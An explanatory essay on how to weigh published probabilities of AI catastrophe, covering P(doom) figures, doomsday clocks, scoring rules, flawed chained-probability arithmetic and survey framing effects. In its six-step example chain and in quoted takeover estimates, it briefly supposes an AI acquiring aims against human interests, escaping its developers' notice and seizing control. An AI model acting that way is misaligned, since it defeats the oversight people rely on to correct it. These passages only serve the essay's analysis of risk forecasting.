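# How to Weigh Numerical AI Catastrophe Forecasts from Non-Expert Sources

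## What does a number for AI catastrophe mean, and who is a non-expert?

A catastrophe forecast puts a number on large-scale harm from artificial intelligence. The number may be a percentage, a year, the position of a clock hand or the output of a model. Researchers inside AI companies make such forecasts, as do journalists, investors, mathematicians and business schools. The best-known form is P(doom), short for "probability of doom", which is one person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. The term began as half-joking shorthand among people who worried about AI, and newspapers started using it in 2023.

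In September 2026 it reached a much wider audience. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, and publicly warned that AI could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher there, supported him on the social network X. The economist Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes the sentence that made the news: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade".

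### Four kinds of number

Hubinger's figure is a probability by a deadline. It is a lower bound of 10% on the chance that all humans die in the ten years from September 2026. If humans survive that period, that alone will not settle whether 10% was a good estimate.

Forecasts of AI catastrophe often give a date without a probability. *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (Tang, 2026) quotes Coxon's warning that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". "Could" is consistent with a chance of one in a thousand or nine in ten, so humanity's survival into 2031 would not contradict the warning.

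An index reading is a position on a scale that its makers designed. The Swiss business school IMD (2026) moved its AI Safety Clock forward by two minutes in March, to 23:42, and cited advances in the sophistication, autonomy and execution of AI systems. IMD describes the clock as a tool for evaluating the risk of AI systems that operate without human oversight and could do significant harm. The reading is not a probability, even though 23:42 is 98.75% of the way through the day. Readers also cannot compare it with the reading of the older Doomsday Clock, because the two clocks have different makers and cover different dangers. The Doomsday Clock, which stood at 85 seconds to midnight in 2026 according to ITWeb, covers nuclear war and climate change as well as AI.

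A model statistic is the result of putting data or assumptions into a formula. For example, the Lifeboat Foundation's web page *AI Doom Calculator* has sliders for inputs such as the number of secret laboratories and the chance that each one causes disaster. At the settings on display, it gives a "total p(doom)" of 99.87% if governments pause AI development and 17.60% if development stays open. One button restores a set of defaults chosen by the chatbot Grok 4.2. Correlations are also statistics of this kind, calculated from two series of data, and what they imply about the future depends on assumptions that are not in the data.

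### Probability for an event that happens at most once

On the frequentist view, a probability is the share of cases in which an outcome occurs over a long run of repetitions. If an urn holds 400 white balls and 600 black ones, the chance of drawing a white ball is 40%, and about forty of every hundred draws will be white. Hubinger cannot measure the chance of human extinction this way, because the years from 2026 to 2036 will happen only once.

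Some critics conclude that the numbers are meaningless. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls P(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". She argues that the chance of rain is based on physics and long records, and the chance of dying in a plane crash on a century of aviation data. Extinction by AI, she says, has never happened, so there are no past cases to count. In her view, averaging many experts' estimates does not help, because it only combines many baseless numbers into one. She cites the academics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who hold that forecasters of AI extinction have no special knowledge, evidence or models that would make their hunches more credible than anyone else's.

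The main alternative is to read a probability as a degree of belief. On this reading, a person whose probability for an event is 10% should be willing to pay up to 10 pence for a ticket that pays £1 if the event occurs. For extinction the bet is only a thought experiment, since no winner could collect. The person's probabilities must still be consistent with each other. Extinction by 2050 can't have a lower probability than extinction by 2030, and the probabilities of extinction and survival by any given date must add up to 100%. A person who breaks these rules would accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

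The blogger Scott Alexander defends this use of probability in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, an essay from before the 2024 US election. He starts with the example of a team that studies whether people can land on Mars before 2050, and whose leader reports that this is "very unlikely". Her listeners will want to know whether she means as unlikely as a trip to Pluto or to the Andromeda galaxy. Percentages let her distinguish a hundred levels of likelihood instead of the perhaps four that adverbs allow, and space agencies will plan differently for a 5% chance than for a 25% chance.

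Alexander argues that a probability does not measure knowledge, in answer to the complaint that people who give percentages are claiming knowledge they lack. The chance of heads is 50% for a fair coin, for a coin that someone suspects is biased without knowing towards which side, and for an unknown process whose two outcomes a stranger has secretly labelled "heads" and "tails". The number describes how likely each outcome is, and anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports it can ask the speaker. This is correct, but in public debate people usually see the number somewhere like a headline, where they cannot ask the speaker about the evidence.

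Alexander's best argument concerns Samotsvety, a team of forecasters who win contests and sell their estimates to clients. If they put the chance of a president's impeachment at 17%, he writes, that number has properties that 38% lacks. Events to which they assign 17% happen about 17% of the time, they adjust the number sensibly as news arrives, and an oil trader who relied on it would do better over the years than one who always added five points. If a critic refuses to call it a probability, Alexander offers the word "shmrobability" and points out that everyone would go on using it in the same way. But the argument relies on a long record of forecasts whose outcomes are known, and no forecaster has such a record for human extinction. Whether skill at forecasting impeachments carries over to extinction is a question about track records, which the concept of probability cannot answer.

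He grants that people hold probabilities about AI "more lightly" than those about Mars or impeachment. He argues that a person who knew nothing about the matter should say 50%, and that anyone who finds 50% absurd thereby admits to knowing something, for instance that most technologies do not destroy the world. The 50% figure is the weak part of his defence, though the rest does not depend on it. The figure comes from dividing the future into two outcomes, and an equally ignorant person who divided it into extinction, lasting loss of control and neither would give each a third.

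Alexander shows that a one-off probability is a meaningful report of a belief, but he does not claim that this makes the belief a good one. He compares saying that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% to saying that climatologists believe in global warming. Such a statement directs the listener to an expert's arguments and deserves as much weight as those arguments do. He adds that a probability from ordinary people deserves the weight of an ordinary belief. Shendruk's objection therefore still holds as a complaint about evidence, but it does not mean the risk is small. In his 2023 essay *p(doom)*, the cognitive scientist Marcus warns against confusing what people can know with what can happen. He observes that nobody can estimate the danger from synthetic biology precisely, but that this is no reason to skip precautions against it.

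### What counts as doom

People use P(doom) to refer to different events. Some mean the death of every human (Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*), while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. If humanity lost control, most people might survive but have no say in what happens to them. Marcus uses p(doom) for extinction within, say, the next hundred years, and p(catastrophe) for an incident that kills 1% or more of the population, which today would mean over 80 million people. He thinks catastrophe is much more likely, because extinction would require killing people everywhere on earth.

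One person's number can more than double depending on which event it covers. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* reported that Paul Christiano, who had led work on language model safety at OpenAI, saw about a 50% chance of doom. In 2023, Christiano also estimated a 22% chance that AI systems take over, a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly spoils its future in those ten years. A reporter could correctly quote either 20% or 46% as his P(doom).

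News reports drop a forecast's deadline even more readily. McGreevy (2026) kept Hubinger's ten years in the headline of *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. CBS News (2026) gave no time limit in its headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, changed "more than 10%" to a flat 10% and added a condition, "without proper safeguards". Shendruk quoted the post correctly but then restated it as a chance of destruction by 2030.

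If the risk is the same every year, that last slip more than doubles the implied yearly risk. A 10% chance over ten years means about 1.05% a year, while a 10% chance by the end of 2030, a little over four years after the post, means about 2.4% a year. On the same assumption, Hubinger's minimum of 10% over the decade would come to about 4.4% by the end of 2030. It would be lower if the danger grows with time, as his remark in Maxwell that current risks are low would suggest. The added condition also changes the number. Suppose the chance of extinction is 10% without safeguards and 2% with them, and safeguards are as likely as not. The overall chance is then 6%, the average of the two.

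The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has spent decades measuring the accuracy of predictions, asks forecasters for an objective measure of the event and a deadline, according to Harford. Tetlock is now involved in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO), in which AI systems estimate the chance of defined losses, from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. The table lists two of these estimates alongside other public numbers.

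| Who gave the number | Number | Event | Deadline as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, in Harford | over 10% | AI kills all humans | September 2036 |
| AIRO, in Harford | under 0.5% | AI kills about a billion people | 2030 |
| AIRO, in Harford | under 5% | AI kills about a billion people | 2050 |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, in Scribner | 10–25% | a "catastrophic outcome" | none |
| Christiano, in TechRadar | about 50% | "doom" | none |
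| Lifeboat Foundation, open development | 17.60% | doom from AI, nuclear war, nanotechnology, physics experiments or engineered viruses | none |

Only the rows with a defined event and a deadline can be compared. If AI kills all humans by 2036, it has also killed a billion people by 2050, so Hubinger's "over 10%" for the first event implies more than 10% for the second. AIRO gives the second less than 5%, so the two disagree. Nobody can tell whether Amodei and Christiano disagree, since their numbers may describe different events over different periods.

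### Calibration and scores

Forecasters on ordinary questions can be graded on calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of the events a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 20% chance, about 20% happen. Measuring calibration requires many forecasts, and good calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. If it rains on 30% of days in a town, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

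Scoring rules grade calibration and informativeness together. The Brier score for a single forecast is the squared distance between the probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better on both scales, and the forecaster's overall grade is the average over many questions.

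If two people forecast the same event, one at 70% and the other at 95%, and it doesn't happen, their Brier scores are 0.70² = 0.49 and 0.95² ≈ 0.90. The logarithmic score uses the probability each person gave to what occurred, 30% and 5%, so with natural logarithms their scores are −ln 0.30 ≈ 1.20 and −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.00. A forecast of 50% would have had a Brier score of 0.25 and a logarithmic score of 0.69, better than either person's.

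The two rules penalize near-certain misses very differently. If the second person had said 99.99%, the Brier score would have risen only from 0.90 to 1.00, the worst possible score, while the logarithmic score would have tripled to 9.2. The logarithmic score has no upper limit, so one confident miss can ruin a long record. Under both rules, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. A forecaster who believes 70% can expect an average Brier score of 0.21 if she says 70%, and a worse score of 0.27 if she says 95% to sound decisive.

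### Three separate competences

A person can bring three kinds of competence to a catastrophe forecast: knowledge of AI, skill in risk analysis and measured skill in forecasting. People acquire each through different training and demonstrate it with different evidence, and they often have one without the others.

In a CNN interview, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, put the chance of doom at 10–20% and, as Scribner reports, described people who estimate such probabilities as "really just making a wild guess". Harford reports that he also told the BBC that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Hinton's knowledge of neural networks is good reason to listen to him on how they might go wrong, but by his own account he has no reliable method for turning that knowledge into a percentage.

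Skill in risk analysis is the ability to break a danger into parts and work out which of them matter for a decision. In a comment on Marcus's essay, Aryeh Englander, then a doctoral student working on AI risk, set out the usual steps. The analyst first finds the thresholds at which a decision would change. If a government would act the same way at every probability between 10% and 90%, and all plausible estimates lie in that range, the analyst can stop. Otherwise the analyst asks whether more study is worthwhile, splits the problem into sub-questions, asks people who know about each one, and repeats the process for the parts that could still change the decision. An engineer may do this well for dams or reactors but know little about language models.

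Forecasting skill can be measured only by scoring forecasts on questions that have been resolved. According to Astral Codex Ten, the members of Samotsvety are credible because their forecasts have proved accurate. A writer with no degree or job in the field could earn credibility the same way. Fame is a poor substitute for a record of accurate forecasts. Roger Babson, one of the first economic forecasters, tried to base predictions on Newton's ideas. Harford writes that the predictions did not work especially well, but Babson advertised his successes heavily and prospered.

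A non-expert source is one with no demonstrated competence in any of the three, whatever its fame or title. The mathematician and Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers places himself close to that description. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) writes that he joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute although he is no expert, and that until recently his objections to the risk were the kind that make specialists roll their eyes. He thinks mathematical training suits people to contribute, and it does help in checking an argument. But it is not a forecasting record, so a Fields Medal would add little credibility to an estimate, whether that estimate is 0% or 30%.

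## How does a guess come to look like a calculation?

A percentage looks the same whether it comes from a count of past cases, a tested theory or a hunch. Arithmetic can make a hunch even harder to recognise. Multiplying six rough guesses gives an answer with several decimals, although none of the guesses had any. Such an answer has spurious precision, meaning more digits or a narrower range than its method can support.

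### Past cases, theory and judgment

Shendruk cites Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about extinction forecasts, which they explain in full in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic in only three ways: counting past cases, reasoning from a theory, or asking for trust in personal judgment.

A car insurer looks up how many similar drivers had accidents. This gives a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in a chosen comparison class. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that choosing a different class might change a driver's estimated risk by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. Political events are harder to classify. They quote Tetlock on whether Greece would leave the eurozone, which no country had ever done. A forecaster could treat it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an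 international agreement or a forced change of currency. For extinction by AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these helps anyone judge whether companies will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main things a forecaster needs to know.

A good theory can make up for missing cases. Scientists can estimate the chance that an asteroid will cause a global catastrophe, although nobody has observed such an impact. They have records of thousands of small impacts and a physical relationship between an impact's energy and its frequency, so they can extrapolate to large impacts and estimate how large an asteroid would have to be to cause a catastrophe. AI has no equivalent theory. Some researchers have estimated how much computation a human-level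 system would need by assuming it needs about as much as a human brain and making further assumptions about the brain. Even if they were right, their estimate would help predict when such a system might arrive, not whether people could control it.

That leaves judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". Their main evidence is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, in which AI experts and superforecasters (people selected for their accuracy in forecasting tournaments) spent months trying to persuade each other. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The middle half of the experts' answers ran from 0.25% to 12%, a 48-fold range. Narayanan and Kapoor also read the participants' written reasons and found no quantitative models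 behind the numbers.

The best reply is that forecasters can know something they cannot turn into a formula, even when they lack a theory and an obvious comparison class. From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a US government agency, ran forecasting tournaments on questions such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. It did not try to choose questions that suited statistical models. Friedman, Baker and colleagues report in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* that the best participants were not necessarily experts in the subjects and followed no single method, yet predicted events accurately year after year.

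Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for geopolitics but deny that it applies to extinction. The tournament data cannot settle whether it does, because participants made their forecasts on average only 76 days before a question closed. But the objection to numbers without grounds also applies to low estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government owes the public an explanation if it restricts the open release of AI models because of a speculative risk. A government that does nothing because it considers the risk negligible is also relying on an estimate without past cases or theory to support it.

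### Multiplying a chain of steps

A forecaster can make a judgment look more like a theory by breaking it into steps. Suppose that an AI catastrophe requires six things to happen: companies build AI as capable as people, it becomes far more capable, it acquires aims that conflict with human interests, its developers fail to notice, it gains the means to do great harm, and nobody stops it in time. The probability of the whole chain is the product of the probabilities of the steps:

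P(catastrophe) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

If the forecaster gives each of the six steps 70%, the answer is 0.7⁶, or 11.8%. At 60% the answer is 4.7%, and at 80% it is 26.2%, more than five times as high. Few people could defend 70% over 60% or 80% on questions like these, so the decimal place in 11.8% is meaningless. A fair report of her guesses would be "somewhere between 5% and 26%."

Her errors would partly cancel if they were unrelated, but the same person makes all six guesses, and somebody who is too gloomy about one step will probably be too gloomy about the others. Doubt that applies to all the steps at once also changes the best single answer. If she thinks it equally likely that 60% is right for every step and that 80% is right for every step, her probability should be 15.4%, the average of 4.7% and 26.2%, rather than the 11.8% she gets by averaging 60% and 80% first and using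 70% for every step.

The formula is exact only if each number is conditional, meaning the probability of that step given that all the earlier ones have happened. People often judge each step on its own instead, which can change the answer enormously. Suppose each of the six steps is judged 70% likely on its own. If the steps are independent, the chance of catastrophe is 11.8%. If a single fact, such as how hard it is to control advanced AI, decided all six, they would all happen or all fail to happen, and the chance would be 70%. The steps could also be related so that all six never happen together, which would make the chance 0%. The six judgments are therefore consistent with any answer from 0% to 70%.

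The number of steps matters too. A step with a probability of 70% can be split into two steps of about 84% each without changing the product. A forecaster who splits it and gives both halves 70%, because 70% feels right for an uncertain step, cuts her final answer by 30%. With ten steps at 70%, the answer falls to 2.8%. A chain can also exaggerate risk. If six safeguards must all work for humanity to survive, and each has a 70% chance of working, multiplying gives an 11.8% chance of survival and an 88.2% chance of doom.

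Finally, a chain covers only one route to the outcome. If a second, unrelated route has a 10% chance, the total risk in the first example rises from 11.8% to 20.6%. Even with perfect inputs, the product for one route is only a minimum for the total risk.

### How 2.76% became 17.42%

Liam Robins, then a mathematics student at George Washington University, showed the working behind his P(doom), which most people who publish one do not do. In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, Robins (2025) started from a list of eleven claims, each of which contradicts the case for doom. He took the list from Liron Shapira, host of the debate show Doom Debates, who puts the risk at about 50%. Robins gave a 15% chance to the claim that AI won't outperform people at all significant mental tasks by 2040, 30% to the claim that intelligence brings moral goodness, and 20% to the claim that people can learn to align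 superintelligent systems with their makers' wishes. He combined his answers in a flowchart and got 30.63%.

He then reduced this figure three times. He multiplied it by 0.75 because earlier predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters thought the risk was small, and by 0.6 because AI developers and government officials did not seem worried:

0.3063 × 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.0276

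Robins acknowledged that his inputs were weak and said that several came from "vibes". He also reported that he had believed the risk was between 1% and 5% before he began, and his calculation gave a figure in the middle of that range.

Robins made a mistake when he applied the reductions. He called 0.75, 0.2 and 0.6 Bayes factors, or likelihood ratios, each of which is meant to express how much more probable a piece of evidence is if doom is coming than if it is not. Such factors should multiply the odds of an event, but he multiplied its probability. The factors multiply to 0.09, so his method would reduce even certainty of doom to 9%. The correct method converts 30.63% to odds of 0.44 to 1, which the factors reduce to 0.040 to 1, or a probability of 3.8%. The mistake lowered his estimate by a full percentage point, although he stated it to a hundredth of a point.

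Robins's inputs also changed quickly. By 23 June 2025, eleven days after he first published the essay, he had retitled it with a figure of 3.38%. In *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, a debate recorded around that time, Shapira went through the list with him. Robins said he had cut his probability that AI would be aligned by default from 40% to 15% after reading an Anthropic paper on misaligned AI agents. By the end, he had also revised his reductions, and his estimate was about 8%. Shapira warned that "multiplication is fraught with peril" and that viewers should not treat the items on Robins's list as independent. Robins had already merged two of them, on safe development and on a manageable pace of progress, because he thought they repeated each other.

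Robins published a new figure in August 2026 in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*. He dropped the reductions for failed prophecies and calm insiders, and replaced the reduction for superforecasters with a weighted average. He gave 60% weight to the superforecasters' median of 0.88% and 40% to his own result.

| Date | Result of the flowchart | Adjustment | Published figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | 30.63% | multiplied by 0.75, 0.2 and 0.6 | 2.76% |
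| 23 June 2025 | about 37.5% | multiplied by the same factors | 3.38% |
| 6 August 2026 | 42.22% | averaged with 0.88%, which got 60% of the weight | 17.42% |

Most of the sixfold rise in Robins's headline figure over fourteen months came from his change of method, as he pointed out, so it does not mean that the danger grew sixfold. If he had kept the old factors, his new flowchart result would have given 3.8%, less than half a point above the June figure of 3.38%, whereas the new method added more than thirteen points.

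The new method is no firmer than the old one. Robins called the 60% weight "largely arbitrary". A weight of 50% would have given about 22%, and a weight of 70% about 13%. He also mentioned that he could have averaged on a logarithmic scale, and averaging the log odds with the same weights would have given 4.9%. The two numbers in the average also describe different events. The superforecasters were estimating the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, which is neither necessary nor sufficient for every kind of doom. Together, his inputs and methods support something like "a few percent to a few tens of percent". But Robins published every step, so anyone can find these problems, which would be impossible with a bare "17%".

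### Fitting a curve to a date

Forecasters can also produce a precise number by fitting a curve to past data and extending it until something dramatic happens. In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois did this for the human population in a *Science* paper titled "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026".

They began with the standard equation for growth, in which *N* is the population, *t* is time and *a* is the growth rate:

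dN/dt = aN

If *a* is constant, the population grows exponentially and doubles at regular intervals. Biologists who study fruit flies or bacteria usually assume that *a* falls as crowding increases, so that the population levels off. Von Foerster and his colleagues assumed the reverse for human beings. People communicate and cooperate, they argued, so a larger population may be better at overcoming natural hazards and grow faster as a result. They therefore let *a* rise with a power of *N*, and the solution of the equation becomes:

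N = K / (t₀ − t)ᵏ

Here *K* and *k* are constants and *t*₀ is a date. As *t* approaches *t*₀, the denominator shrinks towards zero and the population goes to infinity. With *k* close to 1, each doubling takes about half the remaining time, so infinitely many doublings fit in before the date.

The three researchers collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s and chose the constants that fitted them best. They found *k* = 0.990 and *t*₀ = 2026.87, and the estimates typically lay within about 7% of the curve. This is a very good fit for a formula with only three constants covering two thousand years of history.

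The day in the title comes from the decimals in 2026.87. Since 0.87 of a year is about 318 days, the date falls in the middle of November. But the paper gives a margin of plus or minus 5.5 years, which runs from the spring of 2021 to the spring of 2032. That range contains about 4,000 days, and the title names one of them, a Friday the thirteenth. The choice of day was surely a joke, in a paper that also proposes a "peoplo-stat" to regulate the population and predicts that our descendants will be "squeezed to death". The mathematics still impressed people. TIME told its readers that von Foerster foresaw extinction with "earnest and scholarly equations", not as a mystic would.

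Even the eleven-year range was much too narrow, because it left out the possibility that the curve has the wrong shape. An error of this kind measures only how far *t*₀ could move if the shape is right and the data are noisy. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about AI when they say that a model cannot estimate the chance that it is wrong. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an interactive version of the formula, notes that moving doomsday to about 2100 and setting *k* to 1.17 also gives a reasonably nice fit.

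Von Foerster and his colleagues gave a reason to trust the extrapolation. They calculated that Charlemagne, with the population data of his time, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. In 1960 they themselves had to extend the curve only 4% beyond the last observation. But the hypothetical earlier predictions were accurate only in that they approached the paper's own answer. And although 4% is a small fraction of the years since Christ's birth, the curve climbs from about three billion people to infinity over that stretch. Von Foerster and his colleagues knew the formula failed when run backwards, since it put the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. It also had to fail before 2026, because the planet cannot hold an infinite number of people.

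For decades, however, the population kept up with the curve. Stuart Umpleby's website lists his 1987 follow-up in *Science*, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". In his conference abstract *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the mathematician Brad Willms notes that the population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the predicted date, but that by 2010 the data no longer supported the model. *End of the world in 2026?* says the population and the curve diverged around 2000.

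Checking the growth rate would have revealed the problem sooner than checking the total. Under the formula, growth keeps accelerating and should have reached about 3% a year by 1994. The actual rate has fallen since the 1960s, mainly because of lower birth rates, as the fact-checkers Faktoje (2024) point out. At the start of 2025 the formula gave 96 billion people, while the world had about 8 billion. Vienna's Complexity Science Hub scheduled a conference for 12 and 13 November 2026, ending on the predicted doomsday. Its programme, *13 November 2026 Doomsday Conference*, lists the approaching peak of the world population as a topic.

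According to the paper's subtitle, the population would approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia". With that condition, the date was a projection, which works out where a pattern leads if it continues. A forecast also needs a reason to think the pattern will continue, and a good fit to past data is not enough. People who extend a trend in AI to the year of a catastrophe need the same kind of reason.

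### What the digits tell a reader

Readers can't dismiss every forecast with decimals or trust every forecaster who makes fine distinctions, although two large bodies of data seem to support these opposite rules.

Friedman, Baker and colleagues took 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made in the tournaments of 2011 to 2015 and rounded each one to the middle of a wider category, as if the forecaster had used words. With three categories, for instance (low, medium and high confidence), a forecast of 71% becomes 83.3%. They then measured how much worse the Brier scores became. If the finer distinctions had been noise, rounding would not have worsened the scores.

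| Forecasters | Seven official verbal categories | Three confidence levels | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.7% worse | 11.8% worse | 31.4% worse |
| Untrained individuals | 0.5% worse | 5.9% worse | 15.0% worse |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% worse | 236.1% worse | 562.0% worse |

The seven categories are the phrases that US intelligence guidelines recommend, from "remote" to "almost certain". Every group lost accuracy under every scheme, so the finer distinctions contained real information. The superforecasters' losses look so large partly because their original error scores were very low, which makes any given increase a large percentage. For everyone else, the loss from using the seven categories was reliable but tiny, so an ordinary forecaster who says "62%" gives a reader hardly more information than one who picks the right phrase from the list.

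The researchers also counted how many equal categories each person could use before further detail stopped helping. The average superforecaster could use 11.3, each about nine percentage points wide. Even these forecasters showed no reliable ability to separate 41% from 42% on questions that closed within months. Most participants did not try to; about three quarters of all forecasts were multiples of five.

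Small probabilities need separate treatment, because the difference between 1% and 7% matters far more than the difference between 51% and 57%. When Friedman and colleagues rounded superforecasters' forecasts below about 14% to the middle of that range, the scores became 86% worse on average. So those forecasters could tell very unlikely events from merely unlikely ones. Results for the whole group of forecasters were mixed, and rounding the most extreme forecasts improved the group's logarithmic scores. Decimals are therefore not a fault in themselves. An estimate of 0.1% has one significant digit, compared with four in 17.42%, and may be an honest way to say "about one in a thousand".

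The other body of data comes from the stock market, where analysts predict companies' earnings per share and find out within about a year whether they were right. Researchers examined 389,467 such forecasts, made by 12,508 analysts between 1986 and 2015. They picked out those with more decimal places than was usual among analysts of the same company in the same year. In 2015, for example, 17 of the 20 analysts following the agricultural company Monsanto gave their forecasts to two decimal places, and three gave theirs to three. About 5% of all forecasts had extra decimal places, and they were less accurate than the rest.

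The difference was small, at just under 2% of the gap between the best and worst forecasts for the same company, but forecasts with the extra digits were less accurate in 27 of the 30 years. The digits did not cause the errors, since the forecasts were still less accurate than those of other analysts after the researchers rounded the digits away. Inexperienced analysts and those whose previous forecasts had been poor added the digits more often. Analysts with two years of experience added them in 6.8% of their forecasts, compared with 1.2% for analysts with 23 years. The researchers suggest that inexperienced analysts trusted the output of their financial models too much.

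These findings are compatible because the researchers made different comparisons. Friedman and colleagues compared each forecast with a rounded version of itself, and found that rounding usually loses information. The researchers who studied stock analysts compared different people, and found that those who wrote more digits tended to know less. There is a hint of the same pattern in the tournament data, where participants who more often avoided multiples of ten were no better than others at making distinctions that held up.

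Participants who had answered more questions, worked in a team or received an hour of training in probability could use more categories. Education, numeracy and thinking style made no detectable difference once the researchers accounted for forecasting skill. Friedman and colleagues caution that the link with the number of questions may be partly statistical, since fine distinctions are easier to detect in a longer record. Either way, a fine distinction deserves trust when past results have shown that the forecaster can make it.

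### How numbers affect the people who use them

Leaving numbers out can also mislead readers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the plan's chance of success at about 30%. Their written report to President Kennedy, as Friedman, Baker and colleagues recount, said that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Its author thought people would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable.

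Many intelligence officials nevertheless avoid percentages, because they fear that a number will make a guess look scientific and encourage leaders to act on it. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this fear on 407 national security officials and 3,017 members of the public. In one experiment, participants read about a proposed hostage rescue, a drone strike or a plan to aid local forces in a counterinsurgency. Half saw probabilities in words, such as "likely", and half saw the matching percentages, such as 65%. They rated their support for the action on a seven-point scale.

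The percentages made people more cautious. Among members of the public, average support was 0.45 points lower with numbers than with words. In a group of 199 officials who read only about the hostage rescue, average support fell from 5.33 to 4.52 with numbers, and support for waiting for more information rose from 3.14 to 4.11. A second group of 208 officials, who read all three stories, showed no clear overall effect on support. Numbers did not make any of the groups more eager to act.

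This is good evidence that a percentage does not always mislead decision-makers, but the experiment did not test spurious precision, because it compared "likely" with 65% rather than with a figure such as 64.83%. The proposals were also risky military operations, where caution meant holding back. Someone who reads a percentage for AI catastrophe may think caution means acting, for example by pausing development, and the experiment did not cover choices of that kind.

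Numbers did more harm to the people who had to produce them. In another experiment, participants judged 35 statements about world affairs, most of which had known answers, such as whether Russia's economy grew in 2014. Some gave percentages and others chose from seven phrases. Most people in both groups were overconfident, but those who gave percentages were more overconfident, and the effect was strongest among the least accurate. Friedman and colleagues had expected this might happen, because someone who wants to express a little doubt may start at 100% and come down only to 90% or 95%. In the official guidelines, "very likely" covers probabilities as low as 80%.

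Professional standing gives little protection against this. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed 63,130 judgments by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 58% of the time, and 96% of the officials would have scored better if they had been less certain in every judgment. They were especially prone to believing claims that turned out to be false. These were quick survey answers, made without the research and review that go into a formal intelligence report, so they test intuition. But a percentage that someone gives in an interview or a social media post is usually a quick answer too.

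Friedman found similar biases whether officials used numbers or words, so a ban on percentages would mostly have hidden the overconfidence. Two minutes of training did more good, making the officials significantly less overconfident.

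## How much does the wording of the question decide the answer?

When probabilities are very small, the answer format can matter far more than it did for Friedman's officials. In one case, people from the same sample put the chance that AI ends humanity by 2100 at 1 in 50 or at 1 in 30 million, depending on how researchers asked.

### Percentages and odds

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a public survey alongside its 2022 tournament of experts and superforecasters. The 912 respondents were college graduates, largely from the UK and the US according to Bridget Williams, who wrote up results with the institute. Answering in percentages, they gave median estimates of a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI. The AI figure looked unremarkable because it fell between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%.

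In a follow-up survey, the institute showed people from the same sample ten examples of known probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying by lightning in one's lifetime, and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president. It then asked them to give each risk as a "1-in-X" chance. The median answer was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction by AI. The AI estimate had fallen by a factor of 600,000, although none of the examples involved AI.

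The follow-up changed two things at once, so nobody can tell which one moved the answers. People mostly see odds used for lotteries and freak accidents, and percentages for elections and weather, so the format alone may suggest how likely an event is. The examples may also have acted as anchors, numbers that pull a person's estimate towards them. Separating the two effects would take more groups. One could answer in percentages after seeing that lightning has a 0.0003% chance of killing them, and another could answer in odds after seeing only common events, such as the 1 in 6 chance of rolling a six.

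A reader suggested an experiment much like this in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. An institute employee wrote there that the size of the effect had surprised the team. He expected it to be smaller in the tournament, because most of the experts had already thought through their views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect would be large. If the new format cut the superforecasters' estimates only a thousandfold, their 0.38% would become about 1 in 260,000.

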